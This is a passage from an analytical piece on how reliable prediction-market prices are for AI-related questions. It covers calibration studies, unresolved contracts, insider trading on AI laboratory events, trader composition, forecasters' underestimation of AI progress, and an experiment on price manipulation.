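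The bias doesn't appear in every market, either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no consistent sign of it in sports. In the temperature contracts, Qiu and Qiu found the reverse during the last twelve hours, when favourites were overpriced. Six hours before the day's peak, they were overpriced by about ten percentage points.

### Contracts about one company or one person

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studies 15,516 Kalshi contracts that each concern a single company or individual. They cover subjects such as chief executives' departures, stock-market listings, Tesla's deliveries and words spoken on earnings calls. A contract on whether an AI laboratory's chief executive will leave is of this type.

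YES was too expensive across the whole price range. Only 30.9% of the contracts resolved YES, but traders who accepted posted offers bought YES 60% of the time. These traders lost an average of 1.9 cents a share to the people who posted the offers. On contracts about stock indices, interest rates and other broad measures, the average loss was 0.8 cents.

For prices above 50 cents, this result conflicts with Le's correction for political markets. If a contract on an executive's departure trades at 70 cents, Le's correction would raise the estimate to 83%, while Bartlett and O'Hara's result would lower it a little. The contracts they studied are much closer to the AI case, so the estimate should at least not be higher than the price.

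Below 50 cents, the two results both show that YES is too expensive, and the Tech returns and Bürgi and colleagues' results for cheap contracts are consistent with this. There is therefore a reasonably good case for some downward correction to an AI contract priced at 10 or 20 cents. This corrects only for how traders behave, so a reader would still need the formula from the previous section to account for the chance that the event happens but YES doesn't pay out.

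### Scores for AI questions

Most of the older work that scores AI questions separately comes from Metaculus, which pools people's forecasts instead of using market prices. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a review of its 259 AI questions from 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. AI has changed a lot since then, so this finding is poor evidence of whether today's forecasts expect too much progress or too little.

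In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible values for quantities such as a benchmark score. The analysis used a log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value. A forecast no better than chance scores about zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

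So the forecasters knew something about AI, but much less than about the site's usual subjects. Within AI, their optimism about benchmarks also differed from their optimism about research publications or computing power, by more than chance would easily explain. Even a slope for "AI questions" would therefore mix several different records.

For yes-or-no questions, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a March 2023 analysis that found a worse Brier score on some AI questions than on Metaculus questions generally. Around that time, the site's track-record page showed scores of 0.237 for AI and 0.126 overall. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus rejected the conclusion that its AI forecasts were close to chance, saying that this conclusion rested on a small subset of the questions.

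A higher Brier score doesn't prove that forecasters were less skilled, because their questions may have been harder. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 every time. But the person using the forecast gets less information either way.

Newer accuracy scores are easier to find for whole platforms than for AI questions. Brier.fyi, run by a developer known as wasabipesto, compares accuracy on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi study also has no technology category, but contracts labelled "Other" had one of the larger biases. By the fitted line for those contracts, a contract priced at 5 cents has about a 3% chance of paying out.

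A reader could check the calibration of resolved AI contracts, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose 50 independent AI contracts trade near 20 cents, and 10 of them resolve YES. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 9% or 31%. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 250 independent contracts. In practice it would take more, because AI contracts often resolve together, and one surprise release could settle a dozen of them.

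### Contracts with no outcome

Every score so far leaves out contracts that didn't settle as a definite YES or NO. A disputed contract can still enter the data if the oracle eventually settles it as one or the other. But a contract that pays 50 cents a share, or settles at the last traded price as Kalshi's contract on Cardi B did, has no outcome to compare with its price. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* (2026) analyzes 7,661 contracts and warns that its data omit voided and delisted ones. If badly priced contracts are more likely to be voided or delisted, the remaining data will make the market look more accurate than it is.

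We can bound the error that missing outcomes introduce. Let *r* be the share of resolved contracts that paid YES, and let *m* be the share of all contracts with no outcome. If none of the events in the contracts with no outcome happened, the true share of all events that happened is r × (1 − m). If all of them happened, it is r × (1 − m) + m.

In Le's data, 5.9% of Kalshi's political contracts past their closing date had no definite outcome. If the same share is missing from a group of contracts priced at 20 cents, and exactly 20% of the resolved ones paid YES, the group looks perfectly calibrated. The YES rate for the whole group would be 18.8% (0.20 × 0.941) if every missing contract had resolved NO, and 24.7% (18.8% + 5.9%) if every one had resolved YES. With 30% missing, those limits would be 14% and 44%.

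| Share with no outcome | Lowest possible share of events | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 18.8% | 24.7% |
| 15% | 17% | 32% |
| 30% | 14% | 44% |
| 38% | 12.4% | 50.4% |

The gap between the limits always equals the missing share, so adding more contracts with the same share missing would reduce the ordinary margin of error but wouldn't narrow the gap.

The 15% and 38% rows correspond to real datasets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had outcomes for 3,656 of the 4,308 Polymarket technology contracts with any trades, so about 15% were missing. Weighted by money, the missing share was 9.5%. In the Metaculus tournament, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, which left 38% without an outcome.

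Many of these questions were probably just pending. Some tournament questions had horizons of more than six years, and the Polymarket data stop in March 2026, so recent contracts had little time to resolve. Most pending contracts will eventually get an outcome, so the limits should narrow. Le's 5.9%, however, covers only contracts past their closing date, though some of those may also have been waiting for a source or a ruling.

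Pending contracts can distort an accuracy score. Suppose there are 100 contracts on whether various events will happen by the end of December, and 20 of the events happen by June and another 20 happen between then and the deadline. A contract can pay YES as soon as its event happens, but it can't pay NO until the deadline. A researcher who downloads the data in June will find 20 resolved contracts, all of which paid YES, although only 40% of the 100 will eventually pay YES. Contracts on whether a laboratory will release a model by a deadline often work this way. The safest remedy is to score only contracts whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.

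For contracts that will never get an outcome, narrowing the range requires an assumption about how many of the events happened. If 30% of contracts are missing outcomes, and 20% of the events in the rest happened, then assuming that between 10% and 30% of the missing events happened puts the true share between 17% and 23%. That would be reassuring, but only someone who has looked at the missing contracts can defend the assumption.

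The missing contracts may well contain a higher share of events that a reader would count as YES than the resolved ones do. When nothing happens, an oracle can usually declare NO without much trouble. Disputes tend to start when something happens that nearly fits the rules, like Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl. For questions that nobody could settle even with every fact available, there may be no true share of YES outcomes.

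### From easy questions to hard ones

A good score for a whole platform can hide a bad record on AI. Technology contracts made up 0.6% of the resolved contracts in the Polymarket study, so a typical batch of 1,000 contracts priced at 20 cents would include about six on technology. If the other 994 were perfectly calibrated and all six technology contracts paid YES, the overall share paying YES would be 20.5%, too close to 20% to reveal that the technology prices were badly wrong.

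Platform-wide Brier scores make markets look even more accurate, because many contracts are nearly decided when researchers record the price. A contract at 98 cents that pays YES scores 0.0004. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* reports an average score of 0.025 a day before resolution and 0.042 a month before. Only 29 of its contracts were priced between 65 and 75 cents, and 28 of those paid YES. That looks like a large pricing error, though the author accepts that it may be noise. The low average is therefore weak evidence about how far to trust a price of 70 cents.

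Elections provide a better test, because other forecasts exist for the same events. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket and Kalshi scored 0.040 and 0.041 (lower is better) across 56 state and district contracts in the 2024 American elections. Poll-based forecasts by *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.046 and 0.053. In the Senate races alone, the exchanges barely beat FiveThirtyEight, by 0.090 to 0.094.

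This is good evidence that the exchanges can compete with serious forecasters, but it comes from a single election, in which an error in the polls could have affected many contests at once. Polymarket's score of 0.166 for the national race is about what a constant price of 59 cents on Donald Trump would have produced. If he had lost, the same price would have scored about 0.35.

The election contracts had a known date, a result that officials would publish and plenty of public information beforehand. Le suggests that sports prices are accurate close to the event because anyone can follow scores and injury reports. A contract on whether a laboratory will release a model by Friday shares some of these features. If the rules are clear and many people are trading, a good record on sports and elections is a fair reason to take its price seriously. The record justifies less confidence when the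 deadline is a year away, and even less when only the laboratory's staff know the important facts.

Calibration on resolved contracts can't reveal events that are never reported to the oracle. Consider 100 contracts like the earlier one on stolen weights, each trading at 12 cents. If 12 of them pay YES, the market is perfectly calibrated, but under the earlier guesses about detection and announcement, there would have been about 26 thefts. The undisclosed thefts resolve NO rather than going missing from the data, so the limits in the table don't cover them. A researcher scoring the contracts would assume those thefts didn't happen and count the low prices as correct forecasts.

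## Who is trading and what they can know

Staff at an AI lab may know about a theft of model weights that the public never hears of, and they could bet on it through a pseudonymous account. How much of this private information a price reflects depends on whether the people who have it are trading, and on whether anyone will trade with them.

### How an insider's trade moves a price

Suppose a contract on a model release trades at 30 cents, and an employee knows that the release is on Thursday. Each YES share is worth a dollar to the employee, who gains by buying at any lower price. Buying up the cheapest offers raises the price, which reveals some of what the employee knows to anyone watching. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, used to advertise this effect. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge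 information to the market".

Whoever sold those shares loses, though. People who post offers can't tell whether the next trader is an employee or a hobbyist, so they have to allow for both. Say that 10% of traders know the outcome and the other 90% buy or sell YES at random. The next trader is then a buyer 55% of the time if the event will happen and 45% of the time if it won't. If the estimated chance starts at 30%, a buyer raises it to 34.4%, so people posting offers shouldn't sell YES for less than 34.4 cents. A seller lowers it to 26%, so they shouldn't pay more than 26 cents.

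If half the arriving traders were insiders, those limits would be 56 cents and 12.5 cents. A hobbyist who puts the chance at 40% has no reason to trade at either price. When the hobbyists leave, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and the gap between the two prices widens again. In the extreme case, nobody posts offers and there is no price. Joshua Mitts, a law professor who studies these trades, says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that ordinary customers will avoid a platform known for its insiders.

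The large exchanges are far from that point. Mitts estimates worldwide trading at about $24 billion in April 2026. Bartlett and O'Hara found that traders who posted offers on Kalshi's contracts about single companies and people made money on average, so they lost less to insiders than they earned from everyone else.

Private information can also reach the price very late. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes a Polymarket account that made about $553,000 betting on an American strike on Iran. It placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied a 17% chance.

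*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tried to measure such leaks across Polymarket. Its score divides the price change before the news by the total change from the opening price to the payout. A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 40 cents just before the news and pays a dollar scores 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Nechepurenko listed 32 contracts from publicly documented insider episodes but could score only one, partly because 14 had rules too ambiguous to show when the event happened. That contract, on the approval of American bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, which means only about 1% of its price movement came before the news.

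Among the 88 contracts in the wider sample that had a score, the typical score was negative, meaning prices had drifted away from the right answer before the news. Some of this drift occurs because a contract with a deadline loses value as days pass without news. Adjusting for this brought one group close to zero but left others negative. Only 12 of the 88 scores held up when Nechepurenko slightly shifted the assumed time of the news, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that leaks routinely correct a price well before an announcement.

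### Bets on OpenAI and Google

The clearest AI cases concern product releases. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to the technology news site The Information.

The largest sum came from bets on web searches rather than AI. A trader made $1.2 million by predicting Google's "Year in Search" rankings before their publication, according to *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026). American prosecutors have since charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to win more than $1 million betting on what people were searching for, according to *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (ABC News, 2026).

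In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the article at length. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't check whether the trades moved prices.

The same report includes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. (A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can own several.) The bets concerned the release dates of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and chief executive Sam Altman's job. In the 40 hours before the browser's launch, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

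### How a lucky trader gets flagged

Unusual Whales judged wallets by their age, trading history and bet size, among other factors. A new customer who bets a lot of money on a strong hunch would fit the same criteria.

If 100 new wallets each made one large bet on the week of a launch, choosing at random among five weeks, about 20 would be right. All of those would look like insiders to someone who looked only at the winning bets. The 13 browser wallets are therefore hard to judge without knowing how many similar wallets backed the wrong outcome. Their arrival within 40 hours is more suspicious than their success, but a public rumour could also attract many traders at once, and one person could own all 13.

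Mitts and Ofir ran a much larger screen, covering over 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of wallet and contract on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how far the trader bet in only one direction.

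The screen flagged 210,718 combinations, with a win rate of 69.9% and total profits of about $143 million. Profit was one of the signals used to flag them, so some of that win rate comes from the selection. The result was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance produced in a simulation, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. But the average profit was about $680 per combination, less than most people would expect from trading on stolen secrets.

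The screen can also flag skilled traders. Mitts says that some people built county-by-county models of the 2024 American election, and he counts those models as nonpublic information because nobody else had them. Someone trading on such a model is informed but isn't an insider. Mitts and Ofir also accept that the screen may have flagged unlikely coincidences, or bets that hedged a position elsewhere.

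Even a good screen for insider trading would flag mostly innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose that insiders place 1% of 10,000 large bets, and that a screen catches 70% of those while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. It flags 70 insider bets and 297 others, so only 19% of the flagged bets come from insiders. A reader who sees "suspicious wallets" reported on an AI contract should consider a leak more likely, but probably not close to certain.

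### The rules up to December 2026

OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use confidential information for personal gain, and the company says this includes trading on prediction markets. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) reports that companies such as GoDaddy, Seagate and Emcor have started to mention prediction markets in their rules, but that most companies rely on older, broader wording.

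The exchanges tightened their rules in March 2026. Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome. Kalshi began blocking politicians and athletes from some contracts in advance. It checks customers' identities and lists who is barred from individual contracts. A contract on Tesla's production, for example, bars anyone with material nonpublic information. In May, Kalshi had about 200 open insider trading investigations. A company representative said corporate insider trading was "exceedingly rare if it happens at all", though an exchange has an interest in saying so.

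Kalshi's first punishments were small. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended the editor for two years over about $4,000 of trades.

The first American criminal case came on 23 April 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the indictment of an army master sergeant accused of making $409,881 in thirteen Polymarket trades by using classified information about the operation to capture Maduro. The sergeant has asked the court to throw out the charges, and Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that the judge let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission argue against dismissal. The Google engineer's lawyers filed a similar request in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just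 Gambling* (2026).

By late August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In October, Kalshi was examining bets on who would be chosen as White House press secretary.

The law on insider trading in these markets is unsettled, and Mitts and Ofir list three gaps in it. The main American insider trading doctrines cover securities, which most of these contracts probably aren't. The commission's anti-fraud rule lets people trade on information they obtained lawfully, provided they deceive nobody. Wire fraud law requires the information to have commercial value to the party it came from, which is doubtful for a military plan. The wire fraud case seems stronger for a laboratory's launch date, which plainly has commercial value to the laboratory.

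If enforcement succeeds, ordinary traders will have less to fear and may post better offers, but employees will put less private information into the price. Nearly all the AI trades described above took place before the new rules, so prices may now contain less of what laboratory staff know than they did when those trades were made, especially on Kalshi, which knows its customers' names.

### Which laboratory secrets reach the price

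The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that at least one of them will bet on it. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of betting, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 500 people, 22% with 50 and 2.5% with five.

Many people may know an AI model's release date weeks ahead, including engineers, marketing staff, outside testers and business partners. When a company's board decides to remove its chief executive, the decision may involve only a few directors and a lawyer over a few days. So we should expect prices to reflect inside knowledge far more in markets on releases than in markets on board decisions.

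The AI record fits this so far. Most of the events that Unusual Whales named were launches. The trade it found on Altman's job was a bet on his return, which a new wallet placed two days after the board announced his dismissal in November 2023. The bet made just over $16,000, but it doesn't show that anyone traded on the dismissal beforehand. The pattern could also arise because exchanges list more contracts on launches than on board decisions, so there are more chances to find a suspicious trade.

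The best evidence against the argument is that people appear to have bet on military secrets, even though governments guard them closely. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, when long shots should lose far more often than they win. One strike can settle many contracts at once, so the 52% figure rests on fewer independent events than it seems to. A raid also isn't a secret held by only a few people, since pilots, planners and support crews all have to prepare for it.

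The press secretary case is closer to a board decision. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) describes a handful of small bets that picked the right person. If somebody leaked the choice, decisions known to a small circle can reach a market. But when an exchange lists many candidates, most of them will have a few small backers, and those who backed the eventual choice will look well informed even if they were guessing.

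A third case suggests that how often insiders get a chance to trade matters, as well as how many insiders there are. In *Trading on Violence*, Sethi points to compelling evidence of insider trading before the earnings announcements of several companies that share an auditor. Tupikova covered an employee of the accounting firm KPMG in a September 2026 article, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*. Few people see a company's results early, but an auditor with several clients gets a new chance to trade every quarter. Directors of an AI laboratory rarely vote on removing a chief executive, so they rarely get a chance to trade on such a vote.

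The number of people who know is therefore a useful first guess, but it needs adjusting for how long they have known, how often they get such chances and how much money they could make. The next table applies this to AI questions. Its last column is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Question | Who knows beforehand | How far insiders probably inform the price |
|---|---|---|
| Will the laboratory release a model by Friday? | Many staff, testers and partners | Often, in the last days |
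| Will it release one within a year? | Perhaps nobody, since plans change | Little |
| Will the board remove the chief executive this month? | A few directors and advisers | Rarely, and very late |
| Will the laboratory announce a theft of its weights? | A security team and senior managers | Rarely, and sometimes misleadingly |

The price of the theft contract can mislead because the contract pays on the announcement of a theft. With the earlier contract at 12 cents, an employee who knows both that a theft happened and that the company has decided to keep quiet would profit by buying NO at 88 cents. That pushes the YES price down. An outsider who sees it fall from 12 cents to 6 would conclude that a theft has become less likely, even though the trader who moved the price knows that one took place.

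The employee would earn only 12 cents on each 88-cent share, a 14% return, while someone who knew an announcement was coming could turn 12 cents into a dollar. Low-priced contracts therefore reward leaking that a surprise is coming much more than leaking that none is.

A steady price is stronger evidence that an event isn't coming when insiders would probably have traded on it beforehand. For example, a reader might put the chance of a release this week at 30%. If a release is coming, there might be a 60% chance that insiders will push the price up sharply beforehand, and if none is coming, a 10% chance that rumours will do the same. A jump should then raise the reader's estimate to 72%, and a quiet week should lower it to 16%. For a board decision, those chances of a jump might be 5% and 4%. A jump would then raise a 30% estimate only to 35%, and a quiet week would leave it at about 30%.

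### Whose opinion the price reflects

Most traders aren't insiders, so the price of an AI contract depends mainly on what outsiders think and how much money they have. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) analysed 1.14 billion Polymarket trades from 3.1 million wallets and found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded.

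One wealthy trader can move a market's price far from what most traders believe. Suppose everyone bets their whole budget, as Manski assumes. If 99 traders have $100 each and think an event has a 20% chance, and one trader has $10,000 and thinks it has a 60% chance, the market balances at about 50 cents. Manifold's prices are weighted the same way, by mana instead of dollars.

The 79.2% figure overstates how much a few rich people's opinions dominate Polymarket, because it measures trading rather than holdings. A program that buys and sells the same share a thousand times a day adds a lot to the total, even though its trades reflect no opinion about the event.

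Large traders might be less partisan, since bias costs them more. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues looked at wallets that had bought only Trump shares or only Harris shares in September 2024, and compared how the two camps spread their other bets across subjects in October. On a scale where zero means identical, the camps differed by 0.278 among the smallest buyers, who had spent $1.09 or less, and by 0.073 among the largest, who had spent at least $2,788.

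When the researchers shuffled the candidate labels at random, that gap was within the range expected by chance, although four of their six comparisons held up. Large buyers may also have judged the election with bias even though they chose the same subjects. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* summarises another paper that suggests the opposite, that oversized positions can reflect ideological bias. That paper also found no link between how strongly people expressed themselves in Polymarket's chats and how well they traded, which is a reason to discount confident comments under an AI contract.

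Some people bet on what they hope for, or on what would make a good story. Fans of an AI lab may buy YES on its next model, and its critics may buy YES on a scandal. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI contracts, but it would fit the finding that YES is overpriced on contracts about a single company or person.

Traders who buy long shots tend to keep buying them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of wallets with the strongest habit of buying cheap shares made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases. These wallets lost about as much per dollar as other buyers of cheap shares. The losses appeared at every level of experience, so a reader can't assume that experienced traders have removed the bias from the price of a 5-cent contract.

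The mix of people also varies by subject. Technology contracts drew 1.1% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data, and company and financial contracts make up about 1% of Kalshi's volume. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured who posts offers in 600 Polymarket contracts. The typical contract had the equivalent of 32 equally active people or programs posting offers, but one to three wallets dominated some thinly traded ones, where the price may be little more than one program's estimate.

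Trading programs may increasingly be AI forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) met the founder of a start-up whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament in August 2026. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that how well they do on less usual ones was still an open problem.

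AI trading systems should make prices reflect public information more accurately and quickly, but they don't have access to what a board said in private. Many of them run on the same few models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so agreement among ten of them on a contract may provide much less evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately.

### Does a skilled minority set the price?

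A price could be accurate even if most traders are poor forecasters, as long as enough good ones correct them. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, an April 2026 paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, argues that this is how Polymarket works. Its data covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades from 2023 to 2025.

High profits alone don't prove skill, because with so many accounts some will get rich by luck. The researchers therefore used a randomisation test. Roughly, they kept an account's trades but flipped a coin to decide whether each was a purchase or a sale, repeated this many times, and checked whether the real profit beat the random ones. About 3.1% of accounts passed. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed.

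*Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte) also reports that 44% of the skilled traders still counted as skilled in later data, compared with the roughly 3% we would expect if the label were pure luck. But more than half lost the label, so a good record last year isn't enough reason to copy a wallet's trades.

Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, says that the skilled accounts react to news immediately and that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. The majority of accounts supply most of the trading volume but don't improve accuracy. Their losses pay the skilled minority to take part, which is another reason why losing ordinary traders would hurt a market.

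In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) also find that a few accounts take most of the gains, with the top 1% of profitable users taking 76.5% of the profits across 588 million Polymarket trades. But they are more cautious about attributing those gains to skill. Success persisted only modestly from month to month, and they say sample selection might explain that persistence.

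They also found that winners tend to post offers and wait, while losers accept existing offers. In Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers add that the biggest winners mostly act as market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time, although the biggest losers do this too. A market maker who buys at 29 cents and sells at 31 makes money without knowing whether the event will happen. This is a different skill from forecasting, and it may account for part of the disagreement between the two papers.

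Neither paper attributes traders' success mainly to insider trading. Akey and colleagues consider it an unlikely explanation for the largest winners. Gómez-Cram's team identified 1,950 accounts that might have traded on nonpublic information. Even if all of them were in the skilled group, they would make up less than 4% of it.

Skill and inside knowledge are harder to separate in company contracts. Gomez-Cram reports that Polymarket correctly predicted 78% of earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Sethi noted signs of insider trading on the same kind of contracts, so leaks may account for some of that lead. It would be risky to expect a similar lead on a question where nobody is leaking.

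It is also unclear whether the skilled minority trades AI contracts. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed 15,412 wallets in the top 1% by past profit and found much of their buying in sports and cryptocurrency. It warns that past profits don't establish expertise in any particular subject. Someone who uses a fast program to trade on football scores may never look at a contract on a laboratory's board, particularly if there is only a few thousand dollars to win. A large contract on a model release probably attracts some skilled traders, but a small one on governance may attract none.

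### Most forecasters expected too little AI progress

Good forecasters can also share a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

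Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

Other reviews of forecasts show that the error depends on the group and the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the numerical measures in their own scenario ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later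 revised to about 75%.

If the traders resemble Todd's superforecasters, there is a fair but not strong case for raising a price on whether a model will reach a certain score by a certain date. Todd scored surveys and published predictions, not market prices, and traders may have adjusted after seeing the same surprises. The misses also aren't independent, since one burst of progress can push scores above forecasts on a dozen benchmarks at once.

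There is much less reason to apply the correction to governance questions. Whether a board removes its chief executive depends on a few people's loyalties, the company's legal structure and what its investors will tolerate, so the fact that someone underestimated a mathematics score is no evidence that they also underestimated the chance of a boardroom dispute.

Incidents are a mixed case, because more capable systems can do more damage. Suppose traders see a 30% chance that AI agents will become capable enough to cause a certain kind of accident this year, a 20% chance of such an accident if they do, and a 40% chance that the company will disclose it in time. The product gives a fair price of 2.4 cents. If traders underestimate AI progress and the first figure should be 60%, the fair price doubles to 4.8 cents. But if competition also makes companies more secretive, halving the chance of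 disclosure to 20%, the fair price is 2.4 cents again.

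## How prices and outcomes are manipulated

Some people trade to change a market's price, and a few can influence the event they are betting on or the vote that settles the contract. For example, a contract might pay if a laboratory releases a model by Friday. Somebody who wants the release to look likely can buy YES shares until the price rises from 30 cents to 40. A manager at the laboratory who owns YES shares can bring the launch forward. If the launch slips to Saturday, a holder of UMA tokens who owns YES shares can vote that it happened on time.

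The buyer who only wants a higher price will usually lose money on the shares, and accepts that loss as the cost of influencing people who see the price. The manager and the token-holder want the payout.

### Pushing the price

Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment to measure how long manipulation affects a market's price. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 Manifold markets and randomly chose, for each one, whether to buy YES until the price rose 5 percentage points, buy NO until it fell 5 points, or do nothing. AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets.

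Prices in the YES and NO groups moved differently on average. Because the assignment was random, this difference suggests that the bets had a lasting effect.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the YES and NO groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The gap is between prices pushed in opposite directions, so the effect on one price is about half the gap. Two months after a typical 5-point push, the price was still shifted by almost 3 points.

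Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests two reasons why other traders didn't fully correct the prices. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each corrects only part of an error. In simulations where traders' opinions differed widely, 11 traders eventually undid 40% of a push, while 61 traders undid 82%. Second, traders learn from the price. Someone who sees it rise from 50 to 55 cents may conclude that another trader has information they lack, and raise their own estimate. In the extreme case where everyone takes the market price as their own estimate, nobody sees an error and the push lasts forever.

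The differences between markets fit this fairly well. Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the push in the first week, against 17% for the rest. The top quarter, which averaged 56 traders, undid 37%. Recent activity seems to matter more than the number of traders. Markets with any trading in the day before the bet undid 51%, against 19% for those with none.

Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others. This makes sense if an outside forecast stops people from relying on the market price, but only 9% of the markets were on Metaculus, and a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

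Play money doesn't explain the result either. Starting in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving each price 4 points up or down at random. Their bets averaged $15.72 and totaled $1,729. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, so traders had undone about 42% of the push. That is faster than in the main experiment, but the sample is small, and active markets in the two experiments corrected at similar rates.

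By a rough calculation, traders had little to gain from correcting these prices. If $15.72 moves a price from 50 to 54 cents, it buys about 30 shares at an average of 52 cents. Another trader who is certain that 50 cents was right can push the price back and expect to gain about 2 cents a share, or 60 cents in total, which is too little for most people to research an AI laboratory's board.

### Which markets the experiment left out

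The main study excluded questions that no external event would settle by the end of 2025. In their plan for the study, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2023) wanted to avoid self-referential questions, such as whether a market will resolve above 50%, which may be trivial to manipulate. The final paper adds that questions resolving in, say, 2030 may also be relatively easy to manipulate. So the experiment provides no direct evidence on a question like "Will anyone build artificial general intelligence by 2030?", and its results may understate how easily such a market can be manipulated.

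They also dropped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, worth $2 at the time, to move by 5 points. The experiment therefore shows only that cheap pushes in small markets can last. Nobody has run it on large markets, such as a Polymarket contract with millions of dollars behind it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push would last longer there, because an expensive bet looks better informed and costs more to undo. But large markets also attract richer traders who can afford to undo it.

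Each market received a single bet. A real manipulator could come back whenever the price started to fall.

### Why older studies were more reassuring

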